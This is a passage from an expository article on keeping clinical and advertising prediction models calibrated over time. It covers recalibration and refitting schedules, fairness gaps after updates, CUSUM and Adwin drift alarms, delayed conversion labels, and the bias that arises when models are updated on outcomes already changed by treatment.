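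Schnellinger and colleagues updated every quarter with windows of one, two, four and eight quarters. Mortality fell by 4.6 points in the four and a half years between the midpoints of their two periods, or about 0.25 points a quarter. If it drifts by $r$ per quarter and $m$ patients arrive each quarter, a window of $L$ quarters lies on average $(L+1)/2$ quarters before the patients it will be used on, and the excess Brier score is about

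$$\left(r\,\frac{L+1}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{k\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{mL}.$$

A longer window raises the first term and lowers the second. The next table shows this calculation alongside the Brier scores that Schnellinger and colleagues measured.

| Window | Intercept, calculated excess | Intercept, measured Brier | Refit, calculated excess | Refit, measured Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.0003 | 0.113 | 0.0038 | 0.118 |
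| 2 quarters | 0.0001 | 0.113 | 0.0019 | 0.115 |
| 4 quarters | 0.0001 | 0.113 | 0.0010 | 0.114 |
| 8 quarters | 0.0002 | 0.113 | 0.0006 | 0.113 |

For the intercept, changing the window length makes no difference to three decimal places. The refit needs two years of data to do as well. With that much data it has about 32 deaths per parameter, close to the 31 in a NOCOS window for the seven-parameter logistic regression, where refitting also did about as well as recalibration. Two studies are not enough to establish a rule, but four deaths per parameter is clearly too few for refitting.

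Updating less often also made recalibration worse. When Schnellinger and colleagues updated the intercept every two years instead of every quarter, the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic, a measure of miscalibration across risk groups, rose from 29 to 70. The refit improved with the longer interval because each refit then had two years of new data.

The lung study makes every update look better than it would in practice, because Schnellinger and colleagues used each quarter's outcomes to update the model for the next quarter, even though those outcomes take a year to observe. They acknowledge that the approach is retrospective. A transplant registry updating a model in use would have to rely on outcomes about a year older. At a drift of 0.25 points a quarter, this delay adds about one point of error, so the intercept update would probably still have helped.

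### Updating when nothing has changed

No update in the lung study had a worse Brier score than the unchanged model, but updating can make calibration worse. Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023) found this in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*. In their simulations where the event rate stayed at 5% a year, the updated models' calibration intercepts and slopes were further from their ideal values of 0 and 1 than the unchanged model's. All the models ranked patients by risk about equally well.

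The number of events explains this. The original model was fitted to data from 10,000 people followed for a year, with about 500 events. Each update used three months of new data, which contained about 125 events in the simulations that followed a standing group of 10,000 people and about 25 in those that recruited 1,000 new people a month. A rate estimated from 25 events has a typical error of about 20%, compared with about 4.5% for one estimated from 500. Since nothing had changed, there was no bias to remove, so updating only made the estimates noisier.

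The lung-transplant model had a large bias. Its calibration intercept of −0.75 and slope of 0.79 imply that it predicted an average risk of about 19%, while 13% of patients died. A gap of six points costs about 0.004 on the Brier scale, and estimating a new intercept from one quarter costs 0.0003. So the two studies don't conflict. As a rule of thumb, changing the intercept pays when the average risk is off by more than

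$$\sqrt{\frac{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{n}},$$

which is 1.6 points for a quarter of lung patients and 0.7 points for a NOCOS window. The hospital can't observe the true gap, only an estimate that contains the same sampling error, and this is a good reason to require more than a tiny measured gap before updating. The NOCOS trigger of 0.03 does so: it leaves the model alone unless the measured error averages more than three points.

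When Tanner and colleagues let the event rate fall from 5% to 2% a year, the unchanged model's calibration intercept moved further from zero each quarter. Updating the model corrected most of this drift, and quarterly updates did better overall than a single update. Refitting did no better than recalibration here because only the overall rate had changed.

Refitting did have an advantage when patients began receiving a treatment that wasn't in the model. In the simulations with newly recruited patients, the later calibration intercepts ranged from −0.58 to −1.18 for the unchanged model and from −0.25 to −0.33 for quarterly recalibration, but stayed within 0.02 of zero for refitting. Recalibration could lower everyone's predicted risk by the treatment's average effect, but it couldn't adjust the predictions for treated and untreated patients separately.

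Then Tanner and colleagues simulated making the treatment available first to older people and to a small group with another illness. There were often too few events in the combinations needed to refit the model. They could refit it in only 5% of the simulated datasets at the first attempt and 32% at the last. When they couldn't refit it, they kept the previous version, as a hospital would have to, and refitting gave worse calibration intercepts than recalibration (−0.45, −0.85 and −0.76, compared with −0.29, −0.55 and −0.18).

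Bayesian updating did best in that scenario, with intercepts of −0.04, −0.01 and 0.02. It starts from the old coefficients, slightly widens the uncertainty around them, and adjusts each one as far as the new data justify. It re-estimates the overall event rate almost from scratch every quarter. This allows more variance in the estimates that have enough events to support it. However, the method requires more statistical work, and on real data from a million people a single update took 12 to 24 hours.

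### When the next quarter looks like last spring

Those million people were adults in UK general practice records, and the task was to predict who would catch Covid and die of it within 70 days. Tanner and colleagues fitted a model to the first wave, up to the end of April 2020. They updated it every three months and tested each version on the following three months.

Recalibration failed badly in the winter. The update used data from August to October 2020, when Covid deaths were rare, and the test ran from November to January, when they were more common. The recalibrated model's calibration intercept was 3.16, or roughly 24 times as many deaths as predicted. The unchanged model's was 0.56, or about 1.75 times as many, because the winter wave happened to resemble the one Tanner and colleagues had used to fit it. The recent data were a worse guide than the old data, and a larger sample from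 the same three months would have been just as misleading.

In the same winter, the refitted and Bayesian models had intercepts of −0.04 and −0.01. From the first update onwards, both included the local infection rate as a predictor, which could rise and fall with the wave. But no method was best throughout. In the next three months, the unchanged model again had the best intercept, at −0.49, compared with −0.66 for the recalibrated model and about −1.1 for the refitted and Bayesian models.

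NOCOS was less exposed to this problem because it only predicts survival for people already in hospital with Covid, so it doesn't have to predict how many others will catch it. Tanner and colleagues suspect that a model for people with a positive test would also have been steadier than theirs.

### Retraining every week, every month or never

The most detailed comparison of update frequencies comes from a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) predicted which children arriving at the emergency department would need to be admitted. Using 409,307 visits, they replayed five years under ten schedules, from weekly retraining to none. Weekly retraining gave an average calibration error of 0.031 and a Brier score of 0.113, compared with 0.052 and 0.123 without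 retraining.

Their main measure of calibration was the bed error, the absolute difference between the expected and actual number of admissions among a day's arrivals. The expected number is the sum of the predicted probabilities for those arrivals.

| Retraining | AUROC | Bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
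| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly retraining and needs a quarter of the computing. Retraining every three years gave as good an AUROC as weekly retraining but more than doubled the bed error, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would not have noticed the larger error.

The bed errors look suspiciously small. With 187 arrivals a day and a Brier score of 0.113, chance alone should make the count miss by about 3.7 beds on an average day, even if every probability were right. The errors may be smaller because admissions depend on one another, as when doctors send more children home because a ward is full, or because the calculation averaged over several days before taking the difference. The fall in calibration error from 0.052 to 0.031 doesn't depend on the bed errors.

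Williams and colleagues retrained the whole model, which combined up to four learning algorithms, each time. They did not test recalibration alone. After January 2022, the relationships between admission and predictors such as triage priority changed in ways that retraining can learn but a new intercept can't. With more than 12,000 admissions a year, the hospital also had far more events to learn from than the lung-transplant registry. But the model without retraining had an average calibration intercept of 0.32, which at an admission rate of 20% means it underestimated the risk by about five percentage points. A new intercept alone could have corrected that average error, and the study did not measure how much more retraining would have helped.

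## Three surgical risk models maintained for ten years

Fitting one recalibration map to all of a hospital's patients can improve the average probability while making the probabilities worse for one group. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed three models through ten years of surgery in US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals to see how maintenance affects different groups. The records cover 1,739,666 operations from 2013 to 2023. Men had 91% of the operations, and 79% of the patients were White.

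The models predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of an operation. Each is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They use roughly the same predictors as the American College of Surgeons' public risk calculator, and race is not one of them. Davis and colleagues trained the models on operations from 2013, then ran them on the later operations twice, once with the models unchanged and once with updates.

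### From an alarm to an update

Each model has a running calibration curve, a logistic map from predicted to observed risk that shifts slightly after each new outcome. The distance between a patient's prediction and this curve estimates the model's current error for that patient. A drift detector called Adwin raises an alarm only if recent errors are larger than earlier ones by more than chance would explain. Adwin also returns a window of recent cases, which are used to update the model.

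The next step is a testing procedure that Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019) developed to limit overfitting and account for the size of the window. Here it chose between keeping the current model, adjusting the intercept, adjusting both the intercept and slope, and fitting a more flexible curve, with a preference for smaller changes. It could not retrain the forests, so the updates could do little to change how the models ranked patients.

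| Outcome | Share of operations | AUROC in 2013 | Updates | Calibration after updating | Accuracy after updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1% | 0.877 | 2 (2014, 2018) | Stable | Not restored |
| Readmission | 8.6% | 0.760 | 6 (two in 2014, one each in 2017 and 2018, two in 2020) | Restored | Restored |
| Pneumonia | 2% | 0.851 | 4 (2014, 2016, two in 2020) | Stable | Not restored |

Four of the twelve updates came in 2020, when the pandemic changed the rates of all three outcomes. Another four came in 2014, the first year of use, and some of those may have corrected faults the models had from the start, since the pneumonia model already predicted about 8% too many cases on the 2013 test data.

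### What accuracy measures here

Accuracy is the share of patients whom the model classifies correctly at a chosen risk threshold. Davis and colleagues chose the thresholds that maximised the average of sensitivity (the share of patients with the event whom the model flags) and specificity (the share of patients without it whom the model doesn't flag). These thresholds were 3.8% for death, 8.8% for readmission and 3.7% for pneumonia. Because these events are rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on specificity. The mortality model was 78% accurate in 2013, while a model that predicted no deaths would have been 99% accurate.

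The readmission rate fell from 9.3% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023, so the unchanged model increasingly overestimated risk. Suppose it gives 100 patients a risk of 10%, which is above the threshold for flagging, but only 8 of them return to hospital. The model flags all 100, and its accuracy is 8%. If an update lowers their risk to 8%, below the threshold, the model flags none of them. Its accuracy rises to 92%, but it misses all 8 readmissions. The real results followed this pattern. The unchanged model's sensitivity for readmission rose over the years, and updating reduced it to below its 2013 level.

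Whether that is an improvement depends on what the hospital does when the model flags a patient. If it phones the patient after discharge, finding more of the readmissions might justify the extra false alarms.

For death and pneumonia, updating corrected the probabilities but didn't restore accuracy. One possible reason is that patients became sicker. Heart failure, for example, was present in 9.9% of cases in 2013 and 12.3% in later years. If more patients have a pneumonia risk above 3.7%, a calibrated model flags more of them, and most of those flagged will never get pneumonia. Accuracy then falls even though the probabilities are correct, so there is nothing for a recalibration map to fix. The study doesn't test this explanation.

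### Gaps between groups

Davis and colleagues measured fairness as the difference in a performance measure between Black and White patients or between women and men. The results varied with the outcome and the performance measure.

Differences in calibration by race were mostly stable, with or without updating, except in accuracy for pneumonia. In 2013 this accuracy was 1.3 points higher for Black patients than for White patients, but it then fell faster for Black patients. Updating raised accuracy in both groups but did not remove the gap that resulted.

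The accuracy gap between women and men grew in all three unchanged models. At the start, accuracy was 9 to 12.5 points higher for women, probably because fewer women have complications and so fewer cross the threshold. Updating the models brought the gap close to its original size for readmission, slowed its growth for death, and had no detectable effect on it for pneumonia.

The calibration gap between men and women moved the other way for pneumonia. In the unchanged model, calibration error rose among men and stayed level among women, so the gap narrowed. Updating reduced the error more for men than for women, and in later years the gap was wider than it would have been without maintenance. By this measure, the model was fairer without updates, but only because its predictions for men got worse. A hospital that reports the gap should therefore also report each group's error.

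These results are exploratory. Davis and colleagues tested many trends without correcting for multiple comparisons, though they used a stricter significance level of 0.01. The estimates for women are also noisy because women had only about 3,700 operations a quarter, in which about 36 deaths would be expected at the overall death rate.

### A better average and a worse group

The imbalance between men and women matters because the update minimises error over all patients, and there are ten men for every woman. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 10% risk for 900 men and 100 women. The men's risk then falls to 6%, while the women's stays at 10%. The overall event rate is now (54 + 10)/1,000 = 6.4%, so a new intercept fitted to everyone lowers every prediction to 6.4%.

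| | Men (real risk 6%) | Women (real risk 10%) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model, 10% | 4 points too high | Correct | 3.6 points |
| New intercept, 6.4% | 0.4 points too high | 3.6 points too low | 0.72 points |

The average error falls by four fifths and the gap between the groups' errors shrinks from 4 points to 3.2, but the women's probabilities go from correct to much too low. At the readmission threshold of 8.8%, the model would no longer flag any of them. Further surveillance of the whole population would not reveal this, because 6.4% of the people with a predicted risk of 6.4% do have the event.

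A separate intercept for women would remove the bias, but it would be estimated from only 100 women. By the rule of thumb from the Covid section, its typical error at a 10% risk would be 3 points, barely smaller than the 3.6-point bias it would correct. With 1,000 women the error would be about 1 point, and a separate intercept would clearly help.

Davis and colleagues didn't report a reversal as stark as this one. In the pneumonia model, calibration improved for both sexes, but less for women.

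### How evidence of lost calibration accumulates

Adwin reacts to any rise in the estimated error. Another kind of alarm is designed to detect a specific change that the user chooses in advance. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) adapts the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which factories have used since the 1950s to detect when a production process goes wrong.

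Their chart compares two hypotheses about each outcome $y_t$, coded 0 or 1. Under the first, the model is calibrated and the event has the stated probability $p_t$. Under the second, the event has a different probability $q_t$, given by a logistic recalibration map whose intercept and slope the user chooses. An intercept of $\log\tfrac12$ and a slope of 1, for example, mean looking for a halving of the odds. Each outcome then adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to a running total that can't fall below zero:

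$$W_t = y_t\log\frac{q_t}{p_t} + (1-y_t)\log\frac{1-q_t}{1-p_t}, \qquad S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1}+W_t), \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

$W_t$ is also the model's log loss on that case minus the alternative map's. So the total rises when the alternative map would have predicted better than the model, and it triggers an alarm when it crosses a control limit.

For patients with a stated risk of death of 20%, halving the odds gives a risk of 11.1%. Each survivor adds 0.105 to the total and each death subtracts 0.588. If the model is right, the average change is −0.033 per patient, and the total stays near zero. If the real risk has fallen to 11.1%, the average change is +0.028, and the total reaches 3 after about 106 patients.

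The floor at zero keeps earlier correct predictions from masking a later failure. Without it, 1,000 patients with correct predictions would bring the total to about −33, and it would take more than 1,000 patients with wrong predictions to bring it back to zero.

### False alarms and delay

A higher limit makes false alarms rarer but delays true ones. In the example, raising the limit from 3 to 5 makes false alarms roughly seven times rarer and delays detection by about 70 patients. The time between false alarms grows exponentially with the limit, while the delay grows only in proportion to it.

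Franck and colleagues recalculate the limit at each step. They simulate thousands of outcomes as if the model's probabilities were correct, calculate the total for each, and place the limit so that only a chosen share of the totals exceeds it. The next step continues from simulated totals that stayed below the limit. The limit therefore adjusts to the mix of cases, and the chance of a false alarm stays about the same at every step.

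They tested the chart with a false-alarm rate of 0.005 per step, which should give one false alarm every 200 steps on average. On calibrated predictions, the average time to an alarm was 205 to 234 steps. When they doubled or halved the odds or the slope, it was 14 to 43 steps. Individual runs varied widely, and in a tenth of those on calibrated predictions, a false alarm came within 41 steps.

That rate would be useless for the VA, where surgeons perform about 40,000 operations a quarter. With one step per operation, it would produce about 200 false alarms a quarter. A large system needs a far lower false-alarm rate, and it can tolerate the slower detection that results because cases arrive so quickly.

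Rare events slow detection much more. If the stated risk is 1% and the odds halve, the total reaches 3 only after about 2,000 patients, compared with 106 at a stated risk of 20%. The whole VA performs 2,000 operations in less than a week, but a single hospital might take a year. Both must also wait 30 days for the outcomes.

### Birds and aeroplanes

Franck and colleagues tested the chart on a real classifier using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal. They trained a neural network on 40,000 images to estimate the probability that an image showed a vehicle, and recalibrated it on 2,500 more. Neither set included birds or aeroplanes. They then monitored the network on 3,500 images of the same eight kinds, followed by 4,000 images, half of which showed birds or aeroplanes.

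They set the false-alarm rate at 1 in 100,000 per image. The chart gave no alarm during the first 3,500 images and raised one at image 3,533, the 33rd after the change. In a second version, where the network had seen all ten kinds from the beginning, the chart gave no alarm in 7,500 images.

Detection was quick partly because the new kinds in the experiment appeared all at once and made up half of the images, and the correct labels were available immediately. Franck and colleagues acknowledge that in practice new kinds may appear only now and then, so an alarm would take longer.

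The chart also has to be set to detect change in the right direction. Four versions were run on the same images, one each for higher odds, lower odds, a larger slope and a smaller slope. Only the charts for higher odds and a smaller slope detected the change. A user who doesn't know which change to expect can run all four, but then has to allow fewer false alarms on each to keep the overall rate the same.

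The earlier detector from Davis's group is not limited to logistic regression models, although Franck and colleagues describe it that way. Only its calibration curve is logistic, and Davis and colleagues used it on random forests. Both methods need only predictions and outcomes. In practice, the CUSUM user must specify a change to look for, whereas the Adwin user need not and also gets a window of data for the update.

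In the VA replay, an alarm led straight to the testing procedure and the update, but Franck and colleagues advise against recalibrating automatically, because an alarm may mean that somebody has installed a new version of the model or that new kinds of object have appeared. Their own experiment supports this advice. A new map fitted to the mixed images would probably also lower the network's confidence about dogs and lorries, even though its probabilities for those were already well calibrated. The same problem arose in the example of the men and women. Here the better remedy is to train the network on birds and aeroplanes.

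### Alarms or a calendar

Updating only after an alarm avoids the needless updates that made calibration worse in simulations by Tanner and colleagues. An alarm can also come before the next scheduled update, which would shorten the delay between drift and correction, as Jenkins and colleagues want.

The VA study compared alarm-triggered updates with no updates, so it can't show whether alarms work better than a fixed schedule. A quarterly schedule would have meant 39 updates of each model instead of two, six and four, but the predictions would not necessarily have been worse. With about 390 deaths a quarter, sampling error in a new intercept would shift the average predicted risk of death by only about 0.05 percentage points. In a system this large, scheduled updates waste some work but do little harm. Needless updates do more harm in small hospitals, but alarms are also slow there because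 there are so few events.

A different study by Davis's group did include a model retrained every year. It covered kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation over six years. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* reports that the alarm-triggered approach gave better calibration with one retraining and two recalibrations, while the original model overpredicted risk. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one outcome and comes from one research group.

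The two approaches can also work together. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, a study of intensive-care models, recommends checking the calibration slope, the intercept and the ratio of observed to expected deaths every quarter, and refitting a Platt map only if one of them leaves a preset range. Levy and colleagues used a similar trigger for their Covid model. A fixed check is easier to explain to a hospital committee than a drift detector.

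### Replayed records and live hospitals

Almost all of this evidence comes from replaying old records. In *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025) searched articles published between 2010 and the start of 2024 and found 56 models in clinical use. Only seven (13%) had been updated. Four of the updates were recalibrations, three of them from a single article. Only one of the seven models had a reported age at the update, which was two years. Hospitals may update models without reporting it, so the true share could be higher. Saelmans and colleagues also found no pragmatic randomised trials, which would test whether a model helps patients in ordinary care.

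El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) examined 25 reviews in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* and found that nearly everyone recommends monitoring after deployment but few describe doing it. One review covered 39 sources on monitoring, of which nine described a method that somebody had tested or used in a clinic. Three discussed monitoring for fairness, and only one of those described clinical use. The evidence for automated retraining came mostly from old records or simulated data.

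Davis and colleagues mention two examples from live practice. The American College of Surgeons retrains the model behind its hospital quality comparisons on a fixed schedule, twice a year. Early in the pandemic, a sepsis model began to produce 43% more alerts, so its users switched it off for a time. Neither example is a test of whether recalibration improved patients' care.

A replay can show that an update would have brought the probabilities closer to the recorded outcomes, but not whether staff would have noticed the alarm, agreed to the update or changed a treatment because of it. The outcomes also come from patients whose doctors never saw the model's predictions. When a model is in use, a warning of pneumonia may lead a nurse to get the patient out of bed and breathing deeply, which may prevent the pneumonia and so keep it out of the data for the next update.

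## Late purchases and treated patients: outcomes that mislead the update

When a warning prevents the outcome it predicts, collecting more records doesn't help the next update, because they are all biased in the same direction. Online advertising has a related problem that is easier to fix. The system may record that a customer didn't buy when the purchase is still to come, but it can correct the record once the customer buys.

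### A 10% rate that looks like 1.3%

Many advertisers pay only when a click leads to a purchase or some other action, called a conversion. The platform that sells the advertising space estimates what a click is worth by multiplying the predicted probability that it will convert by the value of a conversion. If a conversion is worth $50, a click with a 10% chance of converting is worth $5. Campaigns and customers change from day to day, so the platform wants to update its predictions from the latest clicks. But those clicks have had the least time to convert, so their outcomes are the least complete.

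Suppose that 10% of clicks eventually convert, and that the delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 7 days. The share of clicks that have converted after $t$ days is then

$$0.10\,\big(1 - e^{-t/7}\big),$$

which is 1.3% after one day, 6.3% after seven and 9.9% after thirty. A platform that counts every other click as a negative and refits the intercept on day-old labels will lower each prediction by about 2.1 on the log-odds scale. It will then value the $5 click at 67 cents and lose auctions that it should have won. A calibration check on the same day-old labels would find nothing wrong.

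The ranking can also be wrong if customers take longer to buy some products than others. A sofa and a phone case might both convert at 10%, with a mean delay of 14 days for the sofa and one day for the phone case. In day-old labels, the conversion rates would be 0.7% for the sofa and 6.3% for the phone case, so a model retrained on them would rank the phone case far above the sofa.

### Chapelle's delay model

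Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, proposed fitting a second model for the delay alongside the conversion model. Let $p$ be the probability that a click ever converts and $1/\lambda$ its mean delay, both of which depend on the features of the click. A click that converts after $d$ days contributes to the likelihood the first expression below, and a click that has not converted after $e$ days contributes the second:

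$$p\,\lambda e^{-\lambda d} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - p + p\,e^{-\lambda e}.$$

The second expression adds the probability that a click will never convert to the probability that it will convert but hasn't yet. In the example, a click that hasn't converted after one day has an 8.8% chance of converting later. That chance falls to 3.9% after seven days and 0.15% after thirty. A day without a purchase is therefore almost no evidence against an eventual one, so it has almost no weight in the likelihood. After thirty days without a purchase, the click counts as an almost certain negative.

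Fresh labels alone can't distinguish a low conversion rate from slow conversions. A 5% rate with a mean delay of 3.2 days and a higher rate with a longer delay can both show 1.3% of clicks converted after one day, but 4.4% and 6.3% after a week. Telling them apart requires older clicks or the recorded delays of earlier buyers.

Chapelle's model also depends on assuming the right distribution of delays. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (Gao and Yang, 2022) reports that in a 2020 dataset from the advertising company Criteo, about 59% of conversions came on the first day and the rest were spread evenly over a long period. A single exponential curve with 59% on the first day would reach 99.8% by the end of the first week. Chapelle's model can fit better than a single curve because it gives each click its own rate $\lambda$, and a mixture of fast and slow exponentials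 has a longer tail. But *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Google, found that delays differed between advertisers, often fitted no standard family of curves, and could change over time.

### Waiting or correcting

If the delay distribution is known, the platform can divide the recorded rate by the share of purchases it expects by that age. After one day this gives 1.33%/0.133 = 10%. The estimate is noisy, and its accuracy depends on the assumed delay. The table shows both problems for 10,000 clicks. In the last column, the true mean delay has risen to 10 days, but the platform still assumes 7.

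| Age of labels | Recorded rate | Typical sampling error after correction | Corrected rate if the mean delay is really 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.3% | 0.86 points | 7.2% |
| 7 days | 6.3% | 0.38 points | 8.0% |
| 30 days | 9.9% | 0.30 points | 9.6% |

Day-old labels need about eight times as many clicks as month-old ones to give the same precision. A large platform has enough clicks, so error in the assumed delay matters more to it, and extra clicks don't reduce that error.

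The drawback of waiting is that month-old labels describe last month's customers. If a sale raises the true rate from 10% to 15%, the corrected one-day figure shows the rise the next day, while the thirty-day figure shows it a month later, when the sale is probably over.

### Reweighting the stream

Platforms can also correct for the missing purchases with importance weights. Some immediately record each click as a negative, then add a second, positive record if a purchase follows. If 1,000 clicks lead to 100 purchases, the data contain 1,000 negatives and 100 positives, an apparent purchase rate of 100/1,100, or 9.1%. Giving each negative a weight of 0.9, the share of clicks that never convert, restores the true rate of 100/(900 + 100), or 10%.

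The weight depends on the rate the platform is trying to estimate, so the platform has to use its current estimate. That does no harm here, because if the platform starts from 5%, the weighted rate comes out at 9.5%, then 9.9%, and settles at 10%. The model can also learn the distorted rate $b$ and correct it afterwards with $p = b/(1-b)$. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Tejani and colleagues, 2019) compared both versions with Chapelle's loss and two other losses for advertising on Twitter.

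Recording a negative immediately is an extreme choice. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* proposes waiting briefly, then weighting each click according to the estimated relationship between the conversions seen so far and the eventual ones.

The simple version misestimates the purchase rate when traffic changes. If clicks double overnight, the day's stream holds 2,000 negatives but only slightly more than 100 purchases, because most purchases still come from the smaller traffic of earlier days. The estimated rate drops to just over 5%, even though customers behave as before.

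### A test on a tenth of the traffic

Estimates of the delay have the same weakness, and Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, built their method around it. Suppose 10% of clicks convert, half of them at once and half ten days later, and daily clicks have grown from 1,000 to 2,000 over those ten days. Today's purchases are 100 immediate ones and 50 late ones. From a naive count, the platform would conclude that two thirds of buyers buy at once. It would then divide today's immediate conversion rate of 5% by two thirds and get an overall conversion rate of 7.5% instead of 10%.

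Li and colleagues compare each group of arrivals with the number of buyers expected from the clicks that could have produced it. In the example, 200 buyers are expected from today's clicks and 100 from the older ones. The ratios 100/200 and 50/100 are equal, which correctly implies that half the buyers buy at once. The expected numbers come from the model's own past predictions. If all of those predictions were 20% too low, the error would cancel out, but it wouldn't if only last month's were.

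They tested it with a 30-day conversion window on public Criteo data and on 174 million clicks from an industrial dataset. Most methods got labels one hour after the click. The last row of the table is a benchmark that gets the complete 30-day labels immediately, which is impossible in practice.

| Method | Log loss, Criteo | Log loss, industrial data |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour labels, no correction | 0.3996 | 0.02545 |
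| Chapelle's model | 0.3970 | 0.02536 |
| Elapsed-time sampling | 0.3939 | 0.02476 |
| Influence functions | 0.3924 | 0.02435 |
| TWICE | 0.3901 | 0.02385 |
| Complete labels at once | 0.3890 | 0.02368 |

*Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that estimates how each late purchase would have changed the model's parameters and adjusts them without retraining.

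TWICE closed about 90% of the gap between uncorrected and complete labels on both datasets, while Chapelle's model closed 24% on Criteo and 5% on the industrial data. When Li and colleagues removed the traffic correction from TWICE, its log loss on Criteo rose to 0.3928, slightly worse than that of the influence functions. AUROC also improved, so part of each gain comes from better ranking. The offline tests include no separate measure of calibration.

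The whole gap on Criteo is oddly small. Predictions uniformly a quarter too low would raise log loss by at least 0.01, which is about the size of the whole gap. Presumably far fewer than three quarters of purchases happen within an hour, so a model fully adjusted to one-hour labels would predict even lower than that. The uncorrected model probably never adjusted fully to those labels, in which case the Criteo column understates the harm they can do.

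Li and colleagues also ran TWICE for eight days on 10% of the traffic in the advertising system of Kwai, a video app from the Chinese company Kuaishou, and waited for the 30-day outcomes before evaluating it. The ratio of predicted to observed conversions was 0.961 for the existing model and 0.990 for TWICE. Revenue rose by 1.9% and conversions by 2.1%, and Kuaishou then moved all its traffic to TWICE.

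The existing model already used importance weights for late purchases, so the test compares two corrections and doesn't show how much either improves on raw labels. The ratio is also a very coarse measure of calibration, since overestimates for some products cancel underestimates for others. Multiplying all the old predictions by 1.04 would also have brought their ratio to 1, and nobody tested how much of the extra revenue this rescaling alone would have produced.

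### A risk that falls because the model works

Waiting long enough lets a platform record late purchases correctly, but it doesn't help with a treated patient, because the outcome without treatment never happens.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, describe the problem in causal terms. Let $X$ be what the model knows about a patient and $Y$ the outcome, with $Y = 1$ if the event happens. The developers fit the first score, $\rho_0$, before anyone uses a score, so it estimates the risk under ordinary care. Doctors then see the score and act on it. A model fitted to the new outcomes estimates something else:

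$$\rho_0(X) \approx P(Y = 1 \mid X), \qquad \rho_1(X) \approx P\big(Y = 1 \mid X,\ \mathrm{do}[\rho_0(X)]\big),$$

where $\mathrm{do}[\rho_0(X)]$ means "calculate the old score and send it to the doctors". The new score is a correct estimate of the risk of patients whose doctors see the old one. But the hospital then withdraws the old score, and with it the condition that made the estimate correct. Liley and colleagues call this naive updating.

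Take patients whose risk is 40% without treatment and 20% with it, at a hospital that treats everyone with a stated risk above 30%.

| Version | Stated risk | Treated? | Events per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| First update | 20% | No | 400 |
| Second update | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| Third update | 20% | No | 400 |

Each update matches the previous period's event rate exactly, but is off by 20 percentage points as soon as the hospital uses it. Over the years, the hospital averages 300 events per 1,000 patients. If it had kept the original model, it would have averaged 200, although that model would have looked badly miscalibrated throughout and set off any drift alarm.

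Recalibrating the model instead of refitting it doesn't avoid this. If the example also includes an equal number of untreated patients with a true risk of 10%, a logistic map fitted to the two observed rates, 20% and 10%, has a slope of 0.45. Effective treatment produced this slope, though statisticians usually read one this low as a sign of overfitting. Updating only the intercept gives the two groups predicted risks of 25% and 5%. The high-risk patients then lose their treatment, and the predictions for the low-risk patients, which were correct before, fall to half their real risk.

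Naive updating does no harm when nobody acts on the score. Liley and colleagues give the example of a later version of EuroSCORE, which surgeons can use to tell patients their risk without recommending for or against an operation. Updating on the replayed Covid and surgery records is also safe, because nobody acted on the scores.

### After many updates

Liley and colleagues write each score as a function of the one before, $\rho_{e+1} = h(\rho_e)$. A higher score prompts more treatment, which lowers the observed risk, so $h$ slopes downwards and exactly one score maps to itself. They prove that if the slope at that score is −1 or steeper, the scores end up alternating between two values unless they start exactly there. If doctors respond weakly enough to the score, it settles at that value. The proof assumes that treatment changes smoothly with the score, so it doesn't cover the 30% threshold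 in the table, but a threshold acts like a very steep response.

Repeated recalibration can settle on a score that is perfectly calibrated but leads to worse outcomes. Suppose that doctors treat patients more intensively as the stated risk rises, so that the real risk is 40% minus half the stated risk. If each update sets the score to the last observed risk, a score that starts at 40% moves to 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and eventually settles at about 26.7%. The score is then perfectly calibrated, because 26.7% of these patients have the event, but that is 67 more events per 1,000 patients than when doctors acted on the original 40% and only 20% had the event.

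Milder treatment also costs less, so this comparison isn't quite fair. Liley and colleagues therefore constructed a case in which the total cost of treatment is the same. The average risk was 42.8% with the settled score and 42.3% with a different scoring rule. The difference is small, but it is enough to prove that repeated updating doesn't always find the best use of a limited budget.

Naive updating can also make an improved method look worse than the one it replaces. In a simulation, Liley and colleagues replaced a crude model that gave only two risk values with a logistic regression. When fitted to patients whom no score had affected, the regression had an average error of 0.056, compared with 0.124 for the crude model. When fitted after doctors had acted on the crude model, its average error in predicting untreated risk was 0.215. A hospital that compared only this last figure with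 the crude model's 0.124 would keep the crude model, even though logistic regression was the better method.

### Predictions that come true

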